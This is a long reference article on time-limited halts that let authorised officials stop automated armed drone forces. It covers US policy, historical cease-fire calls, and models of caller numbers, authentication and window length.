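# Time-limited military halts that lapse unless higher authority confirms them

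## What a time-limited halt is and where military law stands now

A time-limited halt is an order that stops an automated armed force from starting new attacks for a fixed period. Any official on an authorised list may give the order on their own judgement, without prior permission. A senior officer or a collective body may end the halt early or confirm it, which keeps it in force beyond the fixed period. If they do neither, the halt lapses and the force may start new attacks again. Somebody reviews the episode afterwards.

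An automated force consists of armed units whose weapons can select and engage targets without a fresh human decision each time. This is close to the definition in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, which calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can attack without the operator's consent, but not a homing missile that a sailor fires at one chosen ship. The vocabulary is disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The narrower question of whether a person still decides before each attack matters for a halt, because that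 person can stop the attack by declining to approve it.

The official who starts a halt is the caller. The rule is unusual because the caller need not command anything. Armies run on a chain of command, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines as the designated succession of people through whom authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. A staff lawyer or safety officer advises the people in that chain but is not part of it. With a halt power, such an adviser could interrupt an order passed down from a general, and the rest of the design is largely meant to make that acceptable.

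The rule must then specify what the force does while halted. At a minimum, the force starts no new engagements. Drones already in the air, munitions already on their way, reconnaissance and self-defence each need separate provisions, because "stop" means something different for each. The rule must also set the window, which is the fixed time a halt stands without confirmation. Its drafters must choose whether the window starts when the caller gives the order or when the units receive it, because a jammed radio link can cause a long delay between the two.

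Confirmation is a decision by higher authority to keep the halt in force after its time limit expires. Without it the halt lapses, so a senior officer who is asleep, cut off or unwilling to take a position in effect allows the attacks to resume. A rule could instead keep the halt in force until somebody lifts it, and much of the argument is about whether a senior officer's silence is more dangerous when it ends a halt or when it prolongs one.

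In the last step, a reviewer decides separately whether the halt was warranted and whether it was abusive. A halt is warranted if a fully informed reviewer would have kept it in force. It is abusive only if the caller knew the grounds were false or used the power for a purpose the rule does not allow. An officer can therefore call an unwarranted halt in good faith, on evidence that looked alarming at the time but turned out to be wrong.

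### Why many people may stop the force, and none of them for long

The case for time-limited halts is that wrongly stopping an attack is much easier to undo than wrongly carrying one out. A force can usually carry out a halted attack later, with some loss of surprise or opportunity, but deaths from an attack on the wrong building are irreversible. It therefore makes sense to let many people order a halt, since the person who notices the problem may be quite junior.

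Even if each mistaken halt does little harm, the harm adds up, and giving many officials the power to order halts with no time limit could disable a force altogether. A time limit caps the hours lost to each mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty officials hold the power, each makes one mistaken call a year, and a halt lapses after six hours. If no one confirms or repeats a mistaken halt, the force loses at most 120 hours in the year. Without the time limit, one mistaken call would idle the force until somebody with authority noticed it and decided to lift it, and an official who wanted to cripple the force would need to call only one halt.

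Even a short halt can do serious harm. The Department of Defense directive has a category for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. For these weapons, halting can be more dangerous than continuing, the reverse of the usual case, because a two-minute halt while missiles are inbound could lose the ship. The argument for an easy stop is strongest for planned strikes on fixed targets that will still be there tomorrow. It is weak for defensive fire, and a rule that treated both alike would be a bad one. An idle force is not necessarily safe, and under the directive's definition of "failure", reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level expressly does not mean never engaging targets.

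### An invented case

Later sections return to the following invented case. A brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, operates a force of automated armed drones. Each evening the staff draws up a target list, partly with software, and the brigade commander approves it. The drones search for the listed targets through the night and attack them without further human approval. At two in the morning the duty legal adviser, a captain, compares the list with a map of sites that the laws of war protect and finds that the list includes a hospital and a waterworks.

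She cannot tell whether the entries are mistakes. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, and the intelligence section may know something she does not. The next drones will reach the area within the hour. A time-limited halt would let her stop them first and check the entries afterwards. Otherwise she must reach the commander, who approved the list himself, or persuade the drone operators to switch the system off on her word.

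The Army is already planning forces of roughly this kind. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the acting Secretary of the Army issued guidance on 1 October 2026 calling for autonomous units across aviation, armour and artillery, and for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028.

### What Directive 3000.09 provides

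Under the Department of Defense directive, in force since January 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no test for what is appropriate, but it is more specific about stopping. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. The weapon's controls must give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

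Little of this would help the captain. The duty to break off applies when a weapon cannot keep within its limits, and her brigade's drones are within theirs because the hospital is on the list the commander approved. The operators control the off switch. The directive's legal reviews cover the purchase and modification of weapons, which happened long before tonight. The directive makes clear that the laws of war and the rules of engagement still bind everyone involved, and an operator who learns that a target is a working hospital has strong reason to stop. But the directive gives a legal adviser no power to make the operator stop.

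The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, treats the directive's standard as meaning in practice that commanders and operators can understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. This may be a fair description of how the Pentagon wants its weapons to work, but the directive's wording is narrower. It defines one class, operator-supervised weapons, partly by the ability to step in and terminate engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, and it does not extend that definition to every autonomous weapon.

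Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before it enters service. Certain classes of weapon are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the requirement for urgent military need. A halt that needs confirmation would require the same sort of collective judgement during the fighting, when the officials have hours at most and the facts are still coming in.

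### The update that may or may not exist

The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive, or until about 3 September, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a policy of faster adoption. The memorandum also calls for controllable systems, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A halt would fit that definition, but the definition does not specify who may take corrective action or how long it may last.

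The memorandum requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make sure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable an AI system on which troops depend. This rules out a halt power for companies but is compatible with one for officials. The drafters of such a power would still have to take the concern behind the clause seriously, because an enemy would want to seize a channel that can stop a whole brigade's drones. The only power in the memorandum that expires lets an agency head exempt an offending company from contract termination for up to a year. The agency head must report the exemption to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

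Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary a week after the memorandum to object to the pace. He read the existing directive as a guarantee that autonomous weapons "allow for termination", and he feared that a hurried revision would weaken the safeguards and make friendly fire and civilian deaths more likely. He also warned that an adversary might trigger an incident with a hastily fielded weapon in an allied country, hoping that the host would restrict American forces. An official able to stop the force quickly might limit the damage from such an incident, but the adversary could also try to provoke the halt itself.

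It is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published the week the 90 days ran out, treated the revision as still to come. Five news and web searches found neither a new text nor any report that the Pentagon had missed the deadline. The lack of results is weak evidence either way. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, and the department had changed another important document that spring without announcing it. Any new provisions on stopping are therefore unknown.

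### Targeting doctrine and the new command

The other document was the joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026, and Bloomberg News described it in June in a report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

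If forces move that way, the power to halt becomes much more important, because a person who monitors attacks has to interrupt one to stop it, while a person who initiates every attack can prevent one by doing nothing. Human control would then depend largely on the rules about who may interrupt. NDTV reported that the doctrine leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever automated tool they use. Someone outside the chain of command who called a halt would take over part of the timing for one window. A Pentagon official disputed the premise, telling Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. By that account, the United States does not yet have an automated force.

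Human approval can also become cursory. In the Lieber Institute analysis, Mako and Al-Thani cite accounts of Israel's Lavender system, which produced tens of thousands of potential human targets in the war in Gaza and left operators about twenty seconds for each. They add that American doctrine differs. Still, an official who can stop the whole list for some hours has a chance to examine it that an operator with twenty seconds per target lacks.

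A power to halt an AI system is of little use in a unit where nobody sees what the system is doing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, of ten officials who were each involved in building a military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

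The organisation that might one day write such rules is still being set up. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, it would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military. In October the National Law Review described the command as a concept. The president may establish it himself, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and some of its planned budget powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memo of 30 November that set 7 January 2027 as the latest date for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable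 unmanned systems and get them into use quickly. The published wording includes no authority to stop these systems, so it is too early to assume that the new commander would be the person who confirms halts.

### Whether anyone has written a lapsing halt

Congress is also considering rules for military AI and autonomous weapons. Senators Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons, and would also make it policy to maximise autonomy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it is uncertain whether the Senate's draft rules will reach final passage. A House committee wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting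 and Planning*. Its members were concerned about AI that generates target lists, as in the captain's case.

The international debate has been about control in general. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states at United Nations talks in Geneva in March 2026 supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or something close to it. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Either phrase could accommodate a time-limited halt, but neither specifies who can call one, how long it lasts or who must confirm it.

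A short search found no law, military doctrine or published proposal in any country for a halt that lapses after a fixed period unless higher authority confirms it. The 2023 directive certainly does not contain one, but the evidence for everything else is thin. The search did not include other countries' military manuals or a clause-by-clause reading of the pending American bills, and classified rules are unavailable. The separate parts of such a halt are much easier to find. Soldiers on a firing range can already call a cease-fire, and civilian law has long included emergency orders that expire unless a court or legislature renews them.

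## Who may start a halt and what it stops

Armed forces already let junior people stop weapons they do not command. On 14 June 1898, during the Spanish-American War, American marines were attacking a Spanish camp at Cuzco Well in Cuba when shells from an American ship, the *Dolphin*, drove one of their platoons from its position. Sergeant John Quick signalled to the ship with a flag, and the shelling stopped. The story appears in the introduction to the US Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer, Spotter, and Controller* (1998), a field manual for people who direct artillery, ships' guns and aircraft onto targets.

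### Stop calls already in use

The modern version of Quick's signal is the call "check firing". Under the US Marine Corps manual, anyone of any rank can give it to a ship when an unsafe situation becomes apparent, without having to explain why, and the ship stops firing instantly. Firing resumes only after the caller announces "cancel check firing". The halt has no time limit, and the rule has no provision for anyone else to cancel it if the caller dies or loses the radio.

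The same words stop artillery and mortars, even in final protective fire, a prearranged barrage that a company commander orders to keep the enemy from crossing the defensive line. The barrage usually falls 200 to 400 metres in front of friendly troops. The manual does not specify who may halt it. A halt can do the most harm during defensive fire, but the manual probably allows one because a small error at that range puts shells on the defenders.

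"Check firing" is a combat procedure. The US Army's *FM 6-30*, a manual for artillery observers, describes its methods as those that units use in combat, and peacetime training follows them.

The equivalent on a firing range is "cease fire". An American manual for the .50-calibre machine gun, archived online by The Black Vault, requires anyone who notices an unsafe condition to call it immediately. Firing resumes only when the officer in charge directs it. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* lets anyone make the call. Shooters then take their fingers off the trigger, put their weapons on safe and wait for instructions, again with no time limit.

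These rules are for training, and the US Army and Marine Corps (2012) treated their range safety regulation as only advisory for deployed units in combat. The two services have since replaced it with a single joint publication, according to *Redefining Range Safety*, an article from the military news service DVIDS. The new publication may treat combat differently. Camp Ripley Training Center (2026), a military training site in Minnesota, had updated its own rules to match the new publication by January 2026.

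Pilots say "knock it off" to end a mock fight. The US Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) lists the grounds, which include a developing danger, an unexpected aircraft in the area, bad weather, a malfunction that affects safety, and a pilot losing track of the situation. Crews also use the call when the exercise has met its goals or no longer can. Every aircraft answers in turn with its call sign, stops manoeuvring and moves to a safe altitude clear of the others. Nobody resumes until the flight lead, the mission commander, the exercise director or a representative gives verbal clearance. A narrower call, "terminate", stops one fight within a larger exercise when safety is not at stake, and the pilot gives that fight's location so that the others can continue. A Navy training text on the website Navy Flight Manuals lets any member of a formation make either call.

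None of these calls expires, so somebody always has to lift the stop. This works because that person is usually on the same radio net or a few metres away. The captain in the invented case, alone with a suspect target list at two in the morning, may be unable to reach anyone who can lift a halt, so a time limit starts to make sense.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Sergeant Quick was at the scene, and most of these calls deal with a hazard, usually to the caller's own side, that anyone present can recognise. But the captain has only two entries on a list that look wrong. She also wants to stop a whole force, possibly for hours, whereas "check firing" interrupts one fire mission. A drone, unlike a gun crew that hears a shout, responds only to signals its designers provided for.

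### What more callers buy and what they cost

Suppose that n officials can halt the force and that each of them independently notices a real fault with probability p. All of them miss it with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one notices it with probability 1−(1−p)^n. If p is 0.3, one official catches 30 per cent of faults and ten together catch 97 per cent. Likewise, if each official wrongly halts the force on a given day with probability q, the chance of at least one false halt that day is 1−(1−q)^n. The table sets q at 0.001, or roughly one mistake per official every three years.

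| Authorised callers | Chance that at least one notices a real fault | Days a year with a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 97% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 7.2 |
| 200 | practically 100% | 66 |

Both probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Going from ten callers to twenty raises the chance of detection by less than three percentage points and doubles the number of false halts. With 200 callers, a false halt comes every five or six days, and if each lasts six hours, the force loses about 400 hours a year. A brigade of 3,000 that copied the firing-range rule and let anyone call a halt could expect three false calls a day.

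The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general theory in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways for an organisation to screen proposals when its reviewers make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If two reviewers each approve a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, a hierarchy accepts 64 per cent of the good proposals and 9 per cent of the bad, and a polyarchy accepts 96 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. Because a polyarchy accepts more of both kinds, the better choice depends on how many proposals are good and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

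If any one official on a list can start a halt, decisions to halt are made by a polyarchy, where one person's approval is enough. Decisions to attack are then made by a hierarchy, where everyone must agree, because an attack goes ahead only if no one on the list objects. Confirmation puts long halts under a hierarchy too, because a halt continues past its time limit only if both the official who called it and higher authority want it.

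The best length for the list depends partly on how much good it does to catch a real fault and how much harm a false halt does. Let r be the probability of a real fault on a given day, B the benefit of catching it, and C the harm from a false halt. Adding a caller to a list of n helps only if the first n have all missed a real fault, so the expected gain is rBp(1−p)^n. It adds a false halt only if none of the n has already called one, so the expected loss is (1−r)Cq(1−q)^n. With a real fault one day in a hundred and p and q as before, the eleventh caller is worth adding if B is at least 12 times C. The ratio must be about 400 for the twenty-first caller and about 14,000 for the thirty-first. If the choice is between a destroyed hospital and a few hours without attacks, twenty names may well be justified, but it is hard to think of figures that would justify 200.

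A short window makes each false halt less harmful. In this model, halving that harm justifies adding only about two callers to the list, because each new caller is roughly 30 per cent less useful than the one before.

The formula also overstates how many faults a long list of officials would catch, because it assumes that they notice faults independently, which they don't when they watch the same screen. If a wrong target is recognisable on the shared display only half the time, and each official spots a recognisable one with probability 0.6, each official alone still catches 30 per cent of faults. But ten officials together catch 50 per cent instead of the 97 per cent given by the formula, and a hundred do no better, because nobody can notice what the display leaves out. False alarms also cluster. One bad map layer can alarm six officials at once, and a general who receives six calls may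 mistake them for six separate pieces of evidence.

A long list of officials who may call a halt can also make each of them less attentive. The US Army observer manual warns commanders that if they don't assign a task to a specific person, everyone will tend to think it is someone else's responsibility and nobody will do it. If sharing the job among ten officials cuts each one's chance of noticing a fault from 30 to 10 per cent, the ten together catch 65 per cent of faults, about as many as three attentive officials would. Fear of punishment for a mistaken call would lower the figure further. The manual recommends naming the person responsible. A halt rule could do the same by letting twenty officials call a halt but making one of them check the target list each night.

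Another option is to require two callers. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines this kind of arrangement, where a set number of reviewers must agree. With ten officials and the same probabilities, at least two notice a real fault 85 per cent of the time, while two false calls on the same day occur about once in 60 years. Both figures assume that the officials judge independently. The captain would also have to find and persuade a second official before the drones arrive, which is not much easier than finding the commander. Two callers may suit a halt of the entire force in daylight, when the headquarters is full. For one duty officer at night, a single call followed by quick review seems the better arrangement.

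### Choosing the callers and their grounds

If a long list of people who may call a halt adds little because they share the same information, the drafters should choose them more for what they can see than for their rank. A legal adviser has the map of protected sites, an infantry officer knows where friendly troops are, an intelligence analyst may have recent photographs, and a technician can read the drones' fault logs. Five such people could easily catch more problems than thirty who share a single display. Officers outside the unit can also be given this power, much as a Minuteman nuclear missile crew can send a command to inhibit another crew's launch.

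Ordinary artillery already involves people in different positions who can notice a mistake. Under the US Army observer manual, the observer's team is responsible for choosing a lawful target, and under the US Marine Corps manual, a ship can report "will not fire" and give its reason. An automated force has no observer or gun crew for each attack. The people allowed to call a halt have to make up for their absence, and headquarters staff alone would be a poor substitute.

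The drafters must also decide what counts as a reason to halt. "Check firing" requires only an unsafe situation, which is broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers. The US Air Force lists specific triggers for "knock it off" but includes a general one, a developing danger. A similar mixture would suit an automated force: suspected protected sites, friendly troops or civilians near a target, weapons operating outside their limits, signs that an enemy has entered the control network, and any other serious and immediate danger. The general category is needed so that an official can respond to a failure nobody had foreseen, and the list is needed because without one an official could halt the force over disagreement with the campaign.

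A stated reason also helps set the scope of the halt, as when a pilot says which fight to terminate. The captain could say that two numbered entries may be protected sites and halt attacks on those two alone, while the rest of the night's work continues. This partial halt would disrupt very little, but it may be too narrow, because if faulty software put the hospital on the list, it may have added other wrong targets that her map does not show. The rule should let her choose the scope and require no more than a sentence at the moment of the call. A fuller explanation can follow in writing once the drones have stopped.

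### Guarding against a forged halt

The US Marine Corps manual requires observers to prove who they are when they request fire, but its instructions for "check firing", the order to halt fire, mention no authentication or prearranged code. When an observer requests fire, the fire direction centre, which turns requests into orders for the guns, challenges the observer by radio and waits for the right reply. An observer requesting immediate smoke saves time by including the authentication in the first message. The order to start final protective fire also needs a prearranged code or an authentication.

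Requiring less proof for a halt than for an order to fire makes sense if a forged halt wastes a few minutes and a forged order to fire could kill. A forged halt is more dangerous when one message can idle a brigade's drones for six hours, because an enemy about to attack would have a strong reason to send one. The US Air Force bars anyone who practises radio deception in training from using "knock it off" as a trick, presumably because pilots are supposed to obey it without checking, but a wartime enemy would not be bound by that rule.

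The obvious defence against forged halts is to give each caller a personal cryptographic key and have the force ignore halt messages not authenticated with one. Each message must also carry the time or a single-use code, or the enemy could record a genuine halt and replay it later. But keys fail, and people forget them. If one genuine call in ten fails for such reasons, ten independent callers still stop about 96 per cent of faults, compared with 97 per cent if no calls failed. This assumes that the failures are independent. If every key depends on one server, nobody can start a halt while that server is down.

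Keys can also be stolen, which is another argument against a long list of callers. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 10 per cent with ten callers and 87 per cent with 200.

A possible compromise is for the force to stop first and check afterwards. Any message in the right form would stop new attacks for, say, five minutes while the operators challenge the sender. A correct reply would extend the halt to its full window, and no reply would end it. A forger would gain five minutes instead of six hours. After two or three messages had failed the check, the force could require a key before halting again, which would keep the enemy from sending a new forgery every five minutes. The compromise would make little difference to the captain, who has a valid key and about an hour in hand, but it matters more to an infantry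 officer on a bad radio who can see the drones turning towards his own men.

### What the drones do while halted

A shooter who hears "cease fire" can put the rifle on safe and wait, but a pilot still has to fly somewhere, so "knock it off" includes an instruction to move to a safe altitude. A halt order for drones needs a similar instruction about what to do next. It can mean at least four things, which differ in how easily the force can recover when the halt ends.

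The mildest halt bans only new engagements. The drones keep flying, watching and reporting. They can attack again as soon as the halt ends, and the force loses only the targets that moved or hid during it. The drones may even help to settle the question that prompted the halt, for instance by sending back pictures of a suspected hospital. The rule must define when an engagement begins. A sensible definition is the moment a weapon is released or, for a drone that is itself the weapon, the last moment it can safely turn away. If an engagement began when the software selected a target, a drone could select a dozen targets before the halt and still attack them all during it.

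Holding in place goes further. The drones stop moving towards their targets and circle or hover at a set point, preferably away from enemy air defences. This too is reversible, but only while the fuel or battery lasts. A drone with two hours of endurance left and a half-hour flight back to base can hold for at most 90 minutes. After that it must return or crash, even if the window for confirming the halt is still open.

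A recall brings the drones home. Before they can attack, the force must refuel or recharge them and fly the whole route again, so a halt that formally lasts one hour could stop attacks for three or four. The enemy may also see the drones leave and draw conclusions. Some attack drones are built to fly one way and cannot land safely, so recalling them effectively means disposing of them.

The last and least reversible option is to abort weapons already in flight. Nobody can call back an artillery shell. Some guided weapons can turn aside or destroy themselves on command, but only if they have a working radio link and somewhere harmless to come down. Either way the weapon is lost, which is acceptable if it was heading for a hospital but wasteful if it was heading for an ammunition dump nowhere near the disputed entries. An abort should therefore cover only the weapons that the caller's stated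 ground concerns.

The US Marine Corps manual offers a useful model for keeping a stopped force ready. "Check firing" interrupts final protective fire, while a separate order cancels it. Between missions the guns stay aimed at the planned line with ammunition prepared, so the barrage can start quickly. After a cancellation, the unit would have to set it up again. A halt should likewise leave target data, routes and weapon settings in place, because otherwise a mistaken halt of one hour could waste a night's planning. However, the disputed entries should stay blocked until somebody has checked them, or the drones may attack the hospital in the first minute after the halt ends.

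The force also needs to know which drones have received the order. The roll call after "knock it off" shows the leader which pilots have heard it, and drones could likewise reply automatically. Operators should treat any drone that does not reply as still attacking. In training, the US Air Force requires the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft to report a lost link, and crewed aircraft then keep farther away. An armed drone that has lost its link cannot receive a halt order. Its designers can make it hold fire after ten minutes without contact, but then the enemy can halt the force by jamming, without forging a message. If the drone instead keeps following its last orders, the halt fails wherever the jamming is heaviest. Tight limits on the time and area of each mission, which Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders to consider, at least restrict what an unreachable drone can do.

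The captain's best starting point is probably to ban new attacks across the planned target list and put the approaching drones in a holding pattern, while exempting the brigade's defences against incoming missiles and drones. This would keep the hospital and waterworks safe while she checks the entries, and the attacks could resume within minutes if she turned out to be wrong. But drones with 90 minutes to spare cannot hold through a six-hour window, so the longer the halt may last, the more likely it is to become a recall.

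## How long the window should be

The window must give a senior officer time to check the caller's concern without keeping the force idle for longer than the check is worth. Existing legal deadlines are of little use here because they leave time for formal proceedings. Securities and court law set limits of ten and fourteen days, and American hostilities have a sixty-day limit, but the captain's drones can circle for only 90 minutes. The simple model below is original to this reference, and all its figures are invented.

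### A model of the window

Suppose a share w of halts is warranted. An unwarranted halt causes harm c for each minute the force stands idle. A warranted halt causes no harm while it lasts, but if it lapses, the attack goes ahead and causes harm H. A senior officer takes a random time R to review each halt and either end or confirm it. F(t) is the probability that the review ends within t minutes, and f(t) is its density, roughly the probability that the review ends during the minute around t.

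With a window of T minutes, an unwarranted halt lasts until the review ends or the window closes, whichever comes first. A warranted halt lapses if the review is still unfinished at T, which happens with probability 1−F(T). The expected cost of each halt is therefore:

(1−w)·c·E[min(R,T)] + w·H·(1−F(T))

Now add one minute to the window. The extra minute matters only if the review is still pending. With probability 1−w the halt is unwarranted and the force loses another minute, an expected loss of (1−w)c. With probability w the halt is warranted, and the extra minute prevents the harm if the review happens to end during it. The chance of that, for a review that has not ended yet, is f(T)/(1−F(T)), so the expected gain is wH times this chance. The window should close when the chance has fallen to the point where gain and loss are equal:

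f(T)/(1−F(T)) = (1−w)c/(wH)

If the chance of an answer is rising at that point, waiting is about to become more worthwhile, so that is the worst time to close the window.

Suppose that the senior officer is reachable 80 per cent of the time and then answers after 10 minutes on average, with the same chance of answering in every minute. The other 20 per cent of the time, the officer never answers. Suppose also that one halt in ten is warranted, that a minute of needless idleness does 1 unit of harm, and that a wrongly resumed attack does 900, as much as fifteen hours of needless idleness. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.01, so the halt should continue as long as the next minute has at least a 1 per cent chance of bringing an answer.

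At the moment of the call that chance is about 8 per cent. It falls because silence is evidence that nobody is there. After ten minutes without an answer, the probability that the officer is unreachable has risen from 20 to 40 per cent, and after 36 minutes it is 90 per cent. By then the chance of an answer in the next minute is down to 1 per cent, and the window should close. (The exact solution is 10 times the natural logarithm of 36, or 35.8 minutes.)

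| Window | Average length of an unwarranted halt | Warranted halts that lapse | Expected cost per halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 min | 100% | 90 |
| 10 min | 7 min | 49% | 51 |
| 20 min | 11 min | 31% | 38 |
| 36 min | 15 min | 22% | 33 |
| 60 min | 20 min | 20% | 36 |
| 2 hours | 32 min | 20% | 47 |
| 6 hours | 80 min | 20% | 90 |

On these figures, a six-hour window is no better than having no halt, but any window between 25 and 50 minutes performs within 5 per cent of the best one.

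The best window also doesn't depend much on how bad the harm is. If H is 9,000 instead of 900, the best window is about 60 minutes, and each further tenfold increase adds only about 23 minutes. People who strongly disagree about how to weigh a hospital against a night's attacks could still agree on a window of about an hour. The speed of the reviewers matters more. If reachable officers take 30 minutes on average, the window grows from 36 minutes to 67. An army can measure that speed by calling its colonels at night during exercises.

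Whether the power should exist at all can depend on the share of halts that are warranted. If w is 0.01 and H is 900, the right-hand side is 0.11. That exceeds the chance of an answer even in the first minute, so the best window is zero.

### When a time limit gains nothing

Suppose the senior officer always answers eventually, after 10 minutes on average, and an answer is equally likely in the next minute however long the force has already waited. Silence then carries no information, and if the first minute of waiting is worthwhile, so is every later one. Holding until the review ends brings an average loss of 9 per halt, compared with 90 for not halting, and a time limit would only add lapses. If answers took more than 100 minutes on average, the force should not halt at all. A time limit is therefore never the best choice here, provided every idle minute does the same harm.

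A time limit can also do real damage when someone knows roughly when the answer will come. Suppose the only officer who can decide is on a flight that lands in an hour. The loss is 90 if the force doesn't halt and 54 if it holds until he lands. With a 59-minute window the loss is 143, because the force incurs nearly all the loss from waiting and then attacks a minute before the answer. A standard window should therefore allow for predictable delays such as a shift change.

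There are two good reasons for a time limit: continued silence suggests no answer will come, as in the main example, and the loss from standing still can grow. If the officer always answers, but the loss jumps from 1 to 15 a minute once the drones have to turn for home, the halt should end at that moment, even though an answer is as likely as before.

The window should therefore be longer when senior officers are easier to reach. If only 4 per cent of calls go unanswered instead of 20, the best window rises from 36 minutes to 54, because silence is weaker evidence that nobody is there. The expected loss per halt falls from 33 to about 15, a far larger reduction than changing the window alone could achieve.

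### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, reviewers always judge correctly. To allow for errors, let e be the probability that a reviewer ends a warranted halt, g the probability that a reviewer confirms an unwarranted one, and K the loss from each wrong confirmation. The right-hand side of the condition becomes (1−w)c/(wH(1−e) − (1−w)gK), so both errors shorten the window. If reviewers end one warranted halt in five, the window shrinks only from 36 minutes to 33. If they also confirm one unwarranted halt in five, and each such mistake idles the force for another five hours, it shrinks to 14 minutes. Waiting for a review is worth little if the reviewer tends to confirm every halt out of caution.

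It also assumes that resuming the attack causes the full harm. That is too pessimistic if the disputed targets stay blocked after the halt ends, or if the captain uses the time to warn the drone operators. If a lapse causes only a third of the harm, the best window is 22 minutes. A late answer could also prevent some harm after the lapse by stopping the drones on their way to the hospital.

Another assumption, that warranted and unwarranted halts take equally long to review, is probably false. An officer can dismiss an obvious mistake in a couple of minutes, so longer reviews are more likely to concern real problems. If unwarranted halts take 5 minutes to review and warranted ones 15, the best window is about 49 minutes, even though the average review is quicker than under the equal-time assumption.

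Finally, the model treats the reviewer's speed as independent of the window, which is doubtful. If officers tend to answer just before the deadline, however long they have, a longer window mostly prolongs the mistaken halts. But a very short one may lead them to accept what the screen shows without checking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites research which found that people check automated recommendations less carefully as time pressure increases.

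### How long real checks have taken

The best records of senior officers checking an alarming display under time pressure come from American missile warning. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass missile attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. Within a minute, officers elsewhere noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House cover note, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a conference of duty officers had correctly judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes.

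A real launch took about as long to assess. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

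Ending an alert took longer than recognising that it was false. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip caused false missile counts at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter on the June incidents, the bomber crews had orders to start their engines within two minutes. The Pentagon's displays began to show missiles twelve minutes after the first false reading. The conference that followed ended twenty minutes after that, and the bombers stood down a minute later. When the fault recurred on 6 June, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but the bombers stayed on alert until the seventeenth minute.

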